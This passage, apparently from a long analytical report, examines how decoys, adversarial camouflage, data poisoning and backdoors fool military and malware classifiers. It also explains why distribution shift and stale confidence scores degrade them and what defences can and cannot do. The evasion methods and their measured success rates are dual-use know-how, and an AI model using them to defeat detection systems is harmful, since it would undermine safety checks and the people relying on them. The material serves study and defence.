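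Mills reports that in recent US war games, emissions from fake command posts were particularly effective at confusing the other side's targeting. He gives no figures, and the result of a war game depends on its designers' assumptions about how well the sensors work.

A drone can expose a decoy transmitter in an empty field. Mills argues that the deception may still work, because a commander may trust radio intercepts more than visual reports, and contradictory reports cause delay even if nobody believes the false one. He expects electronic deception to become more effective as armies shorten the time between detecting a signal and attacking its source. This seems right, since they will have less time to check.

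Chinese military writers treat false signals as part of a wider programme of "counter-AI warfare". According to Defense One, in May 2025 the army newspaper PLA Daily recommended attacking data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include supplying junk data and using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar image, heat and even engine vibration of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power include striking data centres and flooding the airwaves with noise to tie up the enemy's computers.

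The Chinese list also includes methods used long before a launcher comes into view. One is to slip corrupted examples into the enemy's training data. Another is to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a classifier fail when a chosen trigger appears. Both require access to the enemy's data or software, which a launcher crew doesn't have but an intelligence service might.

Some of these methods are already used in training or offered for sale. In 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added a mix of real and fake targets to its drills, and a company called JX Gauss advertises inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Defense One's account is good evidence that Chinese officers take deceiving AI seriously, but it includes no measurements of how often their methods succeed.

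### Adversarial patterns

An adversarial pattern changes the features that a neural network computes from an image. The network's score is a function of the pixel values, so anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how changing each pixel would raise or lower the score. Researchers put a pattern on a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, simulate views from many sides, and adjust the pattern until the score is low in most of them. An opponent without a copy can compute the pattern against a different network and hope that the effect carries over.

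In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a single graphics processor to compute a camouflage pattern for a car in a driving simulator. They designed it against YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and tested it from all round the car at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain. The detector's average precision was about 90 per cent on the ordinary car and about 3 per cent on the patterned one, so it was nearly useless for finding the patterned car. Unlike precision, average precision summarises performance over all thresholds, and both missed cars and false alarms lower it.

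Much of the gain came from solving two problems with distance and angle. A distant view shows only some points of the surface, so earlier methods adjusted those and left the gaps between them unchanged. Views from different sides can also require opposite changes, which cancel out. Without the two corrections, average precision in a test at varying angles was 12 per cent instead of 2. Some older patterns were much less effective. One from 2021 lowered average precision in the weather tests only from 90 to 87 per cent, so the success of one pattern is weak evidence that another will work.

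The new pattern was least effective at ground level, where the detector's average precision was still 13 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which they left plain, whereas the Russian painters covered theirs. From 60 degrees above, the detector's average precision was only 45 per cent even for the ordinary car, so a detector of this kind would be a poor choice for a drone. The simulated camera was never more than 15 metres away.

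Liang and colleagues also ran a much more modest physical test, in which they printed the pattern on 1:24 scale models of the car and photographed them from three heights and three distances. The pattern still had an effect, but they found real conditions harder than the simulation. The fall from 90 to 3 per cent occurred in simulated weather, and they did not paint a full-size car or test one in real rain.

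They also tried the pattern on five detectors for which they had not computed it.

| Detector | Average precision, ordinary car | Average precision, patterned car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | 90% | 2% |
| DETR | 98% | 6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% | 15% |
| YOLOX | 95% | 23% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% | 28% |
| PVT | 90% | 28% |

An opponent without the enemy's software can therefore still do serious damage, at least in simulation. However, all six detectors share the same training data, a public collection of photographs. A military detector trained on secret images from other sensors may have less in common with them, and the table doesn't show how well the pattern would work against it.

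### Patterns meant to fool people as well

Computed patterns often look garish, so a person who sees one may wonder what it is for. Two studies from 2026 try to make patterns that look like ordinary camouflage.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, computed patterns for a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from detectors, penalising colours far from military greens, yellows and greys. In digital tests, the detector used to compute the pattern missed the wearer 93 per cent of the time, and seven others did so between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. When they computed the pattern against a different detector, that detector missed the wearer 67 per cent of the time and one of the others only 14 per cent, so success depends partly on an opponent's luck in choosing a substitute detector. They then printed the clothes and used a drone to film a person wearing them, and they report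 that the pattern still worked as pose, angle and distance changed.

Yan and colleagues have much weaker evidence that the clothes fool people. With the penalty, a score for how well the colours match the surroundings rose from 64 to 75 per cent, but they did not ask human observers to look for the wearer.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, starts from angular patches in a fixed set of printable colours, like the "splinter" camouflage that some armies have worn. A program may change only the positions of the patches. On synthetic images of people, a strict version of average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 for random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the computed ones. Both kinds of pattern had the same colours and style, so the computed positions caused the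 drop.

The computed patterns depend heavily on their colours, though. Repainting one in a different set of colours removed nearly all of its effect. Changing a single colour could raise the detector's average precision by up to 0.17, so faded dye or mud might spoil the pattern too. The researchers have not yet printed any of the patterns, and they expressly do not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in the field. They do say that a person can't tell a computed pattern from a random one. If so, an observer wouldn't suspect the clothes but could still see the soldier.

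### Kosovo, 1999

Human analysts fall for decoys too. According to Mills, in the Gulf and the Balkans in the 1990s, Western pilots and analysts bombed boards and bed sheets arranged to look like tanks, and overlooked real tanks parked next to burning tyres. NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia relied on pilots and image analysts to identify armoured vehicles in Kosovo. Mills quotes a US defence official who called the Yugoslav army's success with ground decoys one of the big surprises.

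How much armour and artillery NATO destroyed in Kosovo is still disputed. In September 1999, NATO reported successful strikes on 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. In May 2000, Barry and Thomas reported in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* that US Air Force investigators searching on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces.

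The two counts used different evidence. NATO combined site visits with pilots' reports, cockpit video and other images, so its count could include decoys, vehicles hit twice and vehicles that were only damaged. A search on the ground misses wrecks that the Yugoslav army had already towed away. But both tank figures can be right only if 79 of the 93 tanks had been towed away or still worked, which is a lot for an army to manage under observation in a few weeks. The true number is probably well below NATO's figure, but nobody knows how far below.

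The gap shows that a large force with good sensors and human analysts could finish a campaign without knowing, even roughly, how many of its targets had been real. Anyone who wanted to train or test a classifier on those strikes would have had the same trouble labeling the targets. The gap doesn't measure the effect of decoys, because a pilot can also report a hit after missing a real tank.

### How much deception costs and how long it lasts

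According to Mills, some people believe that modern sensors and analysis will make all but elaborate, expensive decoys ineffective. More generally, sceptics can argue that deception costs too much, soon stops working, and rarely defeats a second sensor. Each objection applies more to some methods of deception than to others.

Cost is a weak objection to decoys and paint. A decoy only has to cost less than the weapon or time the enemy wastes on it, and Ukraine makes its decoys partly from scrap. Decoys and paint also require staff, discipline and permission, and the sealed boxes in US supply rooms suggest that these demands are a real obstacle. But an army under daily attack has a stronger motive to meet them than one in peacetime.

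The objection that deceptions soon stop working applies well to painted patterns. Humphreys expects any particular paint job on a lorry to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of images of striped lorries to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. The exchange may still favour the painters, because repainting a lorry takes less work than assembling a new set of training images. Moore has warned of programmers who spend inordinate amounts of time on such problems for very little gain. Simulated images could speed up retraining, and Brave1 says that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but gives no details.

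Decoys stay effective for longer than stripes. Retraining on enough striped lorries helps a classifier recognise them, because they look different from everything else, but it may not help against a good decoy, because images from a cheap drone at high altitude may show no difference between the decoy and the real launcher. The two US officers say that decoys and related techniques have helped Ukrainian Patriot units survive for more than three years.

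A second sensor is the best defence against patterns that change only the visible image. Newdick expects infrared cameras, especially longer-wavelength ones, to have less trouble with striped lorries. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that combine visible and infrared images. One had an average precision of 88 per cent on drone images of vehicles. It still achieved 67 to 75 per cent against three camouflage patterns designed for ordinary cameras, even after Zhu and colleagues had given the patterns a simulated infrared effect.

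They then brought the same detector down to 22 per cent by adding a pattern and also shifting the vehicle slightly in the infrared image, so that its position differed between the two sensors. But they did this by editing the image. Small mismatches do occur when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different moments, but the paper doesn't show how a vehicle's crew could cause one. No opponent has yet been shown to exploit this weakness in the field.

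The second sensor also has to be available. In Ukraine, jamming and air defences keep many of the better surveillance drones away, so the decoys need to deceive only the remaining cameras. An attacker who waits for a clear radar or infrared image might reject most of the decoys, but a real Patriot battery can leave in the meantime.

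## How changing conditions make a trained classifier wrong

Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and what a classifier meets in use, can cause errors even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Objects may look different, appear more or less often, or serve a different purpose. An opponent's new disguise causes errors in the same way. Engineers can correct for some of these changes without checking what the new objects are, but other changes require someone to find out.

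### Appearance, base rate and meaning

A change in appearance alters which inputs a classifier receives but not what each input indicates. When snow falls, a drone's camera records white fields where the training images had green ones, but a launcher should still be labeled a launcher. In fraud detection, customers may switch from laptops to phones, so that most payments come from devices that were rare in the training data.

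When the base rate changes, targets become more or less common, but each kind of object looks the same as before. Before an offensive, an army may bring up more launchers, raising their number from 20 to 100 in every 1,000 vehicles. Before Christmas, honest purchases increase, so the share of payments that are fraudulent falls.

A change in meaning occurs when the same appearance comes to indicate something else. If an army starts hiding rockets under the tarpaulins of civilian lorries, a covered lorry looks the same as before but may now be a launcher. Similarly, a bank's classifier may have learned to trust transfers made from a customer's own phone with the right password. If criminals then talk customers into making the transfers themselves, those details no longer indicate an honest payment.

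Let *x* be an object's appearance and *y* its true category. A pure change in appearance alters *p(x)* but not *p(y | x)*, the probability of each category given the appearance. A pure change in base rate alters *p(y)* but not *p(x | y)*. It also alters *p(y | x)*, but in a way that can be calculated with Bayes' rule. A change in meaning alters *p(y | x)* in a way that a change in base rate can't explain. Real events often combine all three changes.

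Engineers can often handle a change in appearance without labelling new pictures. They compare the new pictures with the training pictures, then retrain the classifier with more weight on the training pictures that resemble the new ones. If the new pictures show snow, for example, this works only if some of the training pictures do too. Otherwise, changing the weights can't teach the classifier what a launcher in snow looks like.

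Elkan's correction adjusts exactly for a change in base rate by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a bank trained its classifier when one payment in 100 was fraudulent, and only one in 400 is now. A well-calibrated score of 0.5, which used to mean even odds of fraud, now means odds of about 1 to 4, or a probability of about 20 per cent.

The bank can estimate the new base rate without labels from the share of payments that raise an alarm, as the analyst did with the launchers. If *a* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the estimate is (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). With a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, an alarm share of 2.195 per cent implies that 0.25 per cent of payments are fraudulent. But the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If that rate had risen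 unnoticed to 2.1 per cent, the bank would estimate that 0.38 per cent of payments were fraudulent, which is about 50 per cent too high.

In *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware detectors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of the base rate by removing harmless apps from a test set until the share of malware rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The detectors were unchanged and their detection rate stayed constant, but their precision rose.

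When the same picture comes to indicate something different, new pictures alone are not enough to correct a classifier. Suppose a drone records exactly the same pictures in two valleys, but one covered lorry in 100 carries rockets in the first valley and one in two does in the second. A procedure that uses only the pictures must give the same answer in both valleys, so it must be wrong in at least one. Somebody has to check what the lorries are carrying.

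### A ceiling on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new setting. Its error there is at most its error in the old setting, plus a measure of the distance between the settings, plus a term that nobody can estimate without new labels. For a classifier *h*, with S for the old setting and T for the new,

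ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D* + λ

The distance *D* depends on the family of classifiers from which the engineers chose *h*. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of pictures in the old setting and some fraction in the new one. *D* is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. Computing it requires only unlabelled pictures from both settings, and Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows.

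The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single classifier in the family could achieve. Calculating it requires knowing the true categories of objects in the new setting.

The proof compares *h* with *h\**, the classifier with the lowest combined error. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *D*, they disagree at most ½*D* more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. The error of *h* in the new setting is therefore at most its old error plus ½*D* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of *h\** in the two settings.

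Engineers who ignore λ can underestimate a classifier's error, as the covered lorries show. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a covered lorry, and that all these lorries were harmless last month and all carry rockets this month. Last month the classifier had an error of 5 per cent, all on other vehicles. The pictures haven't changed, so *D* is zero. But any fixed classifier must be wrong about covered lorries in one month or the other, so λ is at least 10 per cent. If some classifier in the family could label every other vehicle correctly, λ is exactly 10 per cent and the ceiling on this month's error is 15 per cent. The classifier in use still labels every covered lorry harmless, so its error reaches 15 per cent, whereas engineers who measured only the first two terms would have expected 5 per cent.

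Ben-David and colleagues had language tasks in mind, such as filtering spam for a new group of users, and expected labelling to differ little between groups. That is reasonable when users mostly agree on what spam is. But an army that hides its launchers is trying to increase λ, the combined error on the training data and the new data of the best single classifier for both.

The limit can also be much higher than the real error. For example, snow may produce a large *D* without increasing the error of a classifier that ignores the ground. A large *D* is therefore a reason to check the classifier, and a small one is reassuring only if λ is known to be small.

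A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on many old examples and a few new ones, with an adjustable weight on each group. The best weight depends on how much the old and new conditions differ and on the number of examples from each. When they classified the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than training on only the old examples, only the new ones, or both with equal weight.

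### How fast a learner can follow

If labels keep arriving, a classifier can keep learning, and the speed of change becomes the limit. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, worked out how much change a learner can follow. In their model, the learner predicts an object's category, learns the correct answer, and moves on to the next object. Between one object and the next, the correct rule may change for a small share Δ of all objects. They proved that a simple method can keep its error below ε as long as Δ is no more than a constant times

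ε² / (*d* ln(1/ε))

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of possible rules as the size of the largest set of objects that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. For two common families, which separate objects with a flat boundary or with a box, Helmbold and Long also proved that no method can tolerate more change than a constant times ε²/*d*, however much computing power it has.

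The allowed rate of change depends on the square of ε because the learner needs enough examples but can't rely on old ones. The method keeps only the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. To find a rule with error ε, it needs roughly *d*/ε examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The correct rule must not change by more than about ε in total while the method collects them. The allowed change per example is therefore ε divided by *d*/ε, or ε²/*d*.

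Lowering the acceptable error from 10 to 5 per cent cuts the tolerable rate of change to about a quarter, and lowering it from 10 to 1 per cent cuts the rate to about a hundredth. These proportions are useful, although the constants are too loose to convert the rates into a number of days for a launcher classifier. If an army learns the truth about only one object in 100, chosen at random, the correct classification rule can change 100 times as much between labels, and the lowest error the army can count on rises about tenfold.

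Helmbold and Long's guarantee depends on conditions that war rarely meets, most importantly that the true label arrives promptly after every prediction. In Kosovo, NATO still did not know months later how many tanks it had hit, and an army may never learn what was in a lorry it chose not to attack. Helmbold and Long compare their problem to quality control on a production line, where inspecting an item can be expensive or destroy it. A strike that reveals what a vehicle was can also be expensive or destroy the vehicle.

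They also assume that all objects come from one fixed distribution, which rules out a first snowfall, and that the correct rule changes in small steps, which rules out an overnight switch to civilian lorries. The opponent in their model chooses the whole sequence of changes before the learner sees any examples, so it can't react to what the learner does. The correct rule also has to belong to the family the learner is searching. If it doesn't, the rate of change they can tolerate shrinks with the cube of ε, and ε measures only how much worse the learner does than the best rule in its family.

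A real battlefield may be easier than the worst case in that analysis, because many changes don't affect the features the classifier uses. But the analysis gives no basis for expecting a classifier with few, late labels to stay accurate as an opponent adapts.

### The update race

Suppose launcher crews change their disguise every 30 days, and the other side needs 20 days to collect labelled pictures, retrain its drones' classifier and test it. For the first 20 days after each change, the classifier in use has learned only the previous disguises, so it is out of date two-thirds of the time. In general, if an update takes *L* days and the opponent changes disguise every *T* days, the classifier is out of date for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. If *L* is equal to or greater than *T*, it is always out of date.

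If a classifier misses 10 per cent of launchers when up to date and 60 per cent when out of date, and it is out of date for about two-thirds of the month, it misses 43 per cent on average. The tests at the end of each update would show a miss rate of only 10 per cent, because they use pictures of the current disguise, so their results would greatly understate the miss rate for the whole month.

Faster computers may not help much. If collecting labels takes ten of the 20 days, retraining two and testing eight, instant retraining would reduce the share only from 67 to 60 per cent. Skipping the tests instead would reduce it to 40 per cent, but the army might send out a classifier that labels buses as launchers. The calculation assumes that somebody notices the new disguise at once. A five-day delay would raise the share from 67 to 83 per cent.

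How soon engineers notice a change depends on its pattern. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), abrupt changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual or recurring ones require more sophisticated methods that draw on earlier data. Crews that return to an old disguise may gain much more if the engineers have thrown away their pictures of it. Methods that look for change in unlabelled data cannot detect that lorries now carry rockets under their tarpaulins if the lorries look the same as before.

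How quickly an opponent adapts depends on how easily it can test its work. *Trident* (2026) recounts that malware developers often revise their code until no scanner on a public service such as VirusTotal detects it. A launcher crew, by contrast, may have to learn from its losses. Malware defenders usually respond by having experts label a selection of new files at regular intervals and retraining the classifier on them.

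Banks also wait for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for fraud at 30 to 180 days after the decision. If criminals changed their method every 30 days, they would have changed it one to six times by the time the labels arrived. The delay varies with the type of case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites work on card fraud in which most labels were available within several days, after cardholders had time to react, but it puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years.

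### What malware detectors lose over time

Malware researchers have the longest series of measurements, because each file has a date and scanning services eventually agree on what most files are. They often report F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision depends on the share of malware in the dataset, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares aren't directly comparable.

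Pendlebury and colleagues showed that malware detectors can perform much worse on apps newer than their training data. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware, and retested two published detectors. When they drew the training and test apps at random from all three years, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the following two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A random draw puts close relatives of most test malware into the training data, and it lets the detector learn from apps released after those it is tested on.

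They also measured what updates cost. With no new labels, the better of the two detectors averaged an F1 of 0.58 over 24 months.

| Apps labelled over two years | Average F1, better detector | Average F1, other detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The labelled apps in the two middle rows are the ones the detector was least certain about. For the better detector, the first 709 labels gave more than half the improvement that labelling every app would give. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 days, which is longer than the test lasted.

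In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the series to 2025 with more than a million Android apps. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The one built from decision trees, which had the highest F1 at the start, gave the following results.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two held-out months of 2013–14 | 97% | 2% | 2.7% |
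| 2016–17 | 59% | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47% | 64% | 1.3% |

The detector missed more and more malware while its false-alarm rate fell. Haque and colleagues think harmless apps probably changed less than malicious ones. An operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Engineers therefore couldn't rely on a constant rate of decay to schedule updates in advance. About 37 per cent of the apps were malware, far more than on a typical phone, so the F1 scores would be lower in practice. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on that mix, but the measured share may be too low because Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware only if at least four scanners had flagged it, which leaves out malware that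 nearly all of them missed.

Regular updates slow the decline but don't always stop it. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android detectors over the 30 months to December 2024, giving each one 400 new labels a month. Every detector still lost between 0.81 and 1.61 percentage points of F1 per month, or about 10 to 19 points a year. The highest average F1 over the period was 43.5 per cent. The labels were all correct and arrived immediately, which most companies can't expect.

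On three older datasets, however, Herzog and colleagues found a much milder decline or none, and on one of them most detectors improved. How researchers chose the apps may partly explain the difference. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), which introduced the newer dataset, used statistical sampling to set the number of malicious and harmless apps for each month. Herzog and colleagues add that the malicious and harmless apps in that dataset came from the same app market. If the two groups come from different markets, a detector can learn to recognise the market, and its results may look more stable than its ability to recognise malware.

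*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A detector that nobody retrained showed no significant trend in performance over nine months, and it still caught about 92 per cent of malware in March 2020, the worst month for one of the alternatives. But the models inside it were newer than the files, so they may have benefited from later knowledge. The detector did much worse on a collection from another source and period, where it missed about half the malware at its old threshold. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones, so a new threshold, set with labelled files from the new source, could recover much of the loss.

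Fraud detection shows a similar decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a program that flags unusual payments over four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than the original in each period, but their scores also fell.

F1 fell most steeply as the share of fraudulent payments dropped from 3.49 to 3.13 per cent, but that drop explains little of the fall. If precision and the detection rate had both started at 27 per cent, the lower share of fraud alone would have reduced F1 only from 0.27 to about 0.26. New kinds of fraud or new spending habits probably account for most of the rest, though the program was weak from the start.

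These figures can't be used as a monthly rate for launchers. Malware authors can test a new version in minutes, so malware may change faster than conditions on a battlefield. On the other hand, malware researchers get thousands of labels, and their detectors still become less accurate over time.

### Why confidence can stay high

When a classifier's detection rate falls, its scores often don't fall with it. This makes the fall more dangerous, because if the scores dropped too, the system could pass more cases to a person. A classifier computes its score from the object's features and from what it learned in training, and neither contains information about what has changed since. If it gave covered lorries a 3 per cent probability of being launchers last month, it gives them 3 per cent this month, even if half of them now carry rockets.

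An unfamiliar object can even get a higher score than a familiar one. Raw values of 4 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus" gave a launcher score of 0.84. In a simple classifier whose raw values are proportional to the features, an object with every feature twice as strong gets raw values of 8, 4 and 2, and its launcher score rises to 0.98. The formula counts extreme features as stronger evidence, even when the object is unlike anything in the training data.

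Some monitoring software avoids the wait for labels by estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence scores. If the average confidence over 1,000 payments is 95 per cent, it reports an accuracy of about 95 per cent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that such estimates are typically too high after a change in meaning, because they rely on calibration that no longer holds.

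Poorly calibrated confidence scores would still be useful if wrong answers tended to get lower scores than right ones. Herzog and colleagues measured how often a detector was less confident about a randomly chosen error than about a randomly chosen correct answer, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. The figure fell over the 30 months for 13 of the 16 combinations of detector and confidence measure, in one case from 62 to 48 per cent.

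In many cases the errors were among the answers that looked most reliable. The detector with the highest F1 score had a 13 per cent error rate on the 1 per cent of its answers with the highest confidence scores, higher than its overall error rate. One method measured each app's distance from the centre of the known groups. The errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data, although the method was based on the theory that they would lie farther out. Malware that imitates ordinary apps, as a good decoy imitates a familiar launcher, would produce this pattern.

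Changing conditions weaken the reject option, in which a classifier withholds its uncertain answers. If analysts had reviewed the 400 least certain apps each month, about 12 per cent of arrivals, they would have found between 17 and 31 per cent of the errors. For nine of the 16 combinations, withholding uncertain answers lowered F1 on the rest, because the system held back correct detections faster than it removed mistakes. Confidence can also become less informative while accuracy improves. On one older dataset, a detector's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, while the measure of how well its confidence separated errors from correct answers fell from 76 per cent to 46 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

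Better uncertainty estimates help somewhat when the change is not deliberate. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (2021) found this using 24 Android malware detectors and three datasets, and recommended trusting only labels whose uncertainty is below a set limit. But attackers who altered malware specifically to evade the detectors could also make the uncertainty estimates useless.

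## Technical defences and what each can and cannot do

Engineers can defend a classifier in five ways: train it on examples of deception, make it reject unfamiliar objects, add other sensors, check whether an object behaves as its appearance suggests, or keep retraining it. An opponent who knows which defence is in use can usually get round it, though doing so may be slow or expensive.

### Training on deceptive examples

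The most direct defence is to add labelled pictures of disguised targets to the training set. Real pictures of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, made their own with generative AI. They started with 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types, and instructed two image-editing programs, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage without changing the vehicle. People had to check the results because the programs sometimes enlarged or removed a gun barrel. The researchers then trained a detector on a mixture of original and edited pictures.

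They tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Of these, 93 showed foliage, 141 netting, and 69 multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures both finding a vehicle and naming its type. Edited pictures made up a quarter of the training set except in the last row, where they made up half.

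| Pictures added to the originals | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Originals with black bars drawn across them | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Edited by Flux.2 | 87.3 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edited by Qwen after fine-tuning | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, as half the training set | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

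Training on pictures made by Qwen raised the score by 20 points on vehicles hidden by foliage and 14 on those under netting, without lowering it on uncamouflaged vehicles. Some of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles, whatever hid them, since training with crude black bars over the vehicles also raised both scores.

The same method made the detector worse on multi-spectral camouflage. Stein and colleagues think the editing programs had been trained on few pictures of it and so drew it badly. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each showing a vehicle with and without such camouflage. The resulting detector scored up to 4.4 points higher than the original. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the 69 test photographs covered only four vehicle types and scores varied by a few points between training runs.

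The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to find but its type was hard to identify. A drone several kilometres away first has to find the vehicle, and the experiment doesn't show how much edited pictures would help with that. Stein and colleagues also tested only one detector.

An informed opponent can counter this defence with a disguise that the engineers didn't imagine or couldn't draw. The opponent can also use the same tools. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image editing to design camouflage that blends a vehicle into a road, a field or a car park without changing the vehicle's shape.

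Engineers can also train the network on adversarial patterns. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on paired visible and infrared images, the attack still succeeded 52 per cent of the time after this training, down from 78 per cent. Two other defences, which tried to clean the images or the network's features, reduced the rate only to 75 and 73 per cent. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world, so an opponent may not need a new pattern for each defence.

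### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty filter sends an object to an analyst if it lies too far from the training data. Engineers set the limit using familiar objects. If 95 per cent of those objects fall within the limit, the filter unnecessarily sends 50 of every 1,000 ordinary vehicles to an analyst, who needs about four hours to check them at five minutes each.

A novelty filter could expose some disguises. If zebra stripes on a lorry fool a classifier because they are unfamiliar, the filter might flag the lorry for the same reason. This helps only if the lorry has passed pre-screening and somebody has time to look at it.

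*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings a program trained only on familiar objects can't learn to recognise unfamiliar ones of every kind, and gives conditions under which it can. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that learning fails in general when familiar and unfamiliar objects can look the same.

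The reason is the same as with the covered lorries that might carry rockets. A filter should accept such lorries where hidden launchers are rare and flag them where launchers are common, but its training data contain only ordinary lorries and are identical in both cases.

A program can fail to learn to tell familiar objects from unfamiliar ones even when the two never look exactly alike, because it has no information about where the unfamiliar ones will appear. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that this remains true in some cases under a less demanding definition of learning. But Fang and colleagues found that a filter can learn to recognise unfamiliar pictures whose content and style both differ clearly from the training pictures. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

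People who build good decoys try to create the overlap between decoys and real targets that makes learning impossible. An opponent can also use up the analyst's time by painting many harmless vehicles in strange patterns, so that the filter refers them all to the analyst.

### Combining sensors

A second sensor helps to the extent that it works when the first one fails. The probability that both miss a launcher is

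P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose a camera and an infrared sensor each miss 10 per cent of launchers. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of launchers escape both. But if crews use covers that block both visible light and heat, the infrared sensor might miss 80 per cent of the launchers that the camera misses. Then 8 per cent escape both, compared with 10 per cent for the camera alone, so the second sensor adds very little.

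The rule for combining the two sensors' answers also matters. If the system raises an alarm when either sensor reports a launcher, a decoy has to fool only one of them. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and their errors are unrelated, the combined rate is nearly 10 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent, but a launcher then has to hide from only one sensor, and the miss rate rises to 19 per cent. An opponent who knows the rule can use it to choose between hiding launchers and deploying decoys.

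Many newer systems feed both images into one network instead of combining two finished answers. The network merges the features it finds at the same position in each image. The infrared shift in the attack by Zhu and colleagues exploits this step by making the network merge features of the vehicle in one image with features of the background in the other. Some networks correct for misalignment, but they are designed for cameras that are out of line, which shifts the whole picture rather than one vehicle.

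On one detector, a camouflage pattern alone succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Adding the shift raised this to 60 per cent, and further tuning raised it to 64. An attempt counted as a success if the detector found the vehicle at neither its true position nor its shifted one. Patterns and shifts computed for one detector also worked on others, with success rates of 59 to 91 per cent, so an opponent might not need a copy of the detector it wants to fool.

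The vehicle was still present in both images, so the shared merging step failed, not the sensors. Although the shift was only digital, the result is a reason to keep a separate classifier for each sensor, which doesn't depend on alignment, alongside the merged one. Zhu and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

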